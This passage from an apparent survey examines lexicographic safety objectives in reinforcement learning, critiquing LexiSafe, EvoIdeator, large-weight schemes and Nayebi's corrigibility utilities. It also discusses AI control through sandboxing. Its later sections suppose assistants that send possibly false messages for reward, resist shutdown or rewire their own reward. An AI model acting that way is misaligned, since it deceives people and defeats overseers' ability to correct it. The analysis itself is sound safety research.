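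*LexiSafe* (2026) applies the idea to offline learning, where the system learns from a fixed set of recorded data without trying out actions. It trains for safety first and then for reward, with one version for a single safety cost and another for several. On simulated tasks from the benchmarks Safety Gymnasium and Bullet Safety Gym, the paper reports state-of-the-art results against five other safe-learning methods. But the evaluation counts a policy as safe if its cost is below 1 and then compares the safe policies by reward, so it treats safety as a cap on cost. Under strict priority, a policy with a cost of 0.2 would beat one with a cost of 0.9 whatever their rewards.

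Some work uses the word "lexicographic" for rules that have no strict priority at all. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to produce scientific ideas and scores each idea on a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four of the primary items, its reward is the number of primary items met. Otherwise its reward is the number of all items met. If each item counts as 1 or 0, the formula gives these rewards:

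| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |

The stated aim is to satisfy the primary objectives before considering the secondary ones, but the secondary items count only when the primary ones are not satisfied. An idea that meets every item therefore earns less than one that misses two of the most important ones.

### When a large weight imitates priority

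A simpler approach is to give safety a very large weight W and have the agent maximise a single sum, W × safety + reward. Shakerinava and colleagues grant that this may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

Suppose that total rewards never differ by more than 100 and that any two actions that differ in safety differ by at least 0.001. A weight on safety above 100,000 then makes the smallest difference in safety worth more than 100, so the agent always chooses as if safety had strict priority. With finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest positive difference in safety, so a large enough weight exists.

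But how large the weight must be depends on the environment. If a new action is only 0.0001 less safe than the best one, an agent with a weight of 100,001 takes it whenever it brings more than about 10 in extra reward. Without knowing how small the safety differences can get, a designer can't be sure a weight is large enough.

If actions vary continuously, there may be no finite weight on safety that leads to the same choice as strict priority, as with Robert's hospital budget. Suppose a robot that moves at speed x, between 0 and 1, earns a reward of 100x and has a 0.01x² chance of a collision. If collisions have a weight W of at least 5,000, the best speed is 5,000/W. That is 0.05 when W is 100,000, and it never reaches zero however large W is. If safety has strict priority, the robot never moves. The robot is like the driver in Smith's pharmacy example, and anyone who thinks the driver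 should go will prefer a weight to strict priority.

Large weights also make learning harder. If the learner's estimate of safety is off by 0.01, a weight of 100,000 makes that an error of 1,000, ten times the range of rewards. Keeping safety and reward at separate levels prevents errors about safety from swamping the estimates of reward, but it also makes the agent act on those errors, because any estimated difference in safety decides the choice.

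### Ranked objectives for AI systems

Shakerinava and colleagues suggest lexicographic goals for AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems that may be untrustworthy. The first priority could be to keep the system inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and the second could be to complete its task. They add that strict priorities suit only objectives that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon.

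Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, works out a more detailed proposal. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. In Nayebi's basic model, an assistant can act at once, wait for a human to approve or stop the action, or shut itself down. It has five utilities, in this order:

1. Deference: 1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down.
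2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: 1 if all its messages are true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how far it expects other goals to be achievable.
5. Task reward, between −B and B.

Nayebi describes these as "combined lexicographically by strict weight gaps", but the assistant maximises a weighted sum with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. This is an ordinary scalar utility, which satisfies the Archimedean axiom. The weights must meet three conditions:

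- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + B·α₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + B·α₅
- α₄ > (2B/c)·α₅, where c, between 0 and 1, plays the part of the smallest possible impact penalty.

If B = 1 and c = 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet the conditions. If c falls to 0.001, the fourth weight has to exceed 2,000. This is the earlier problem of choosing a weight when the smallest gap is unknown.

Nayebi proves that under these conditions every optimal policy waits for approval, preserves the off switch, sends only true messages and avoids irreversible impact. To prove truthfulness, Nayebi compares true messages with false ones, but the true state is hidden from the assistant, so it may have a useful message that is true with probability 0.99. With the weights above, a 1 percent chance of a false message lowers the expected utility by 0.01 × 2 × 22 = 0.44. If the message raises the expected task reward by 0.5 by helping the human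 decide better, the assistant sends it, whereas an assistant that gave truth strict priority would say nothing.

Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure when the utilities are learned imperfectly. The bound is the combined error multiplied by a constant that depends on the weights. For the weights above, the constant is about 11, so a combined error of 0.01 allows a failure probability of up to 11 percent.

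A further theorem extends the guarantee to many steps with a discount γ, and requires each safety margin to exceed

2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B·α₅).

The margin for low impact is less than α₄. The sum in brackets is more than 4.5·α₄, because α₁ exceeds 1.5·α₄ and both α₂ and α₃ exceed α₄. The requirement can therefore hold only if 9γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, that is, if γ is below 0.1. An agent with such a discount gives a reward one step ahead less than a tenth of the weight of a reward now. No choice of weights can satisfy the requirement once γ is 0.1 or more, because larger weights raise the required margin as well as the margins themselves. Widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, as Nayebi suggests, therefore cannot satisfy it.

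Nayebi motivates the five separate utilities with an impossibility result, which states that no single scalar reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment where it can resist shutdown or rewire its own reward. To avoid this problem, the proposal relies on what the utilities reward, such as waiting for approval, and on the assumption that designers hard-wire them so that the assistant can't replace them. Having several utilities doesn't itself avoid the problem, because their weighted sum is also a single scalar.

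If the five utilities were the levels of a real vector, they would need no weights, and the assistant would never trade truthfulness for task reward. But the low-impact penalty is an average of changes in what the assistant expects, and two useful actions would hardly ever have exactly the same average. The task reward, which ranks below the penalty, would then almost never affect what the assistant does unless its designers also allowed some slack.
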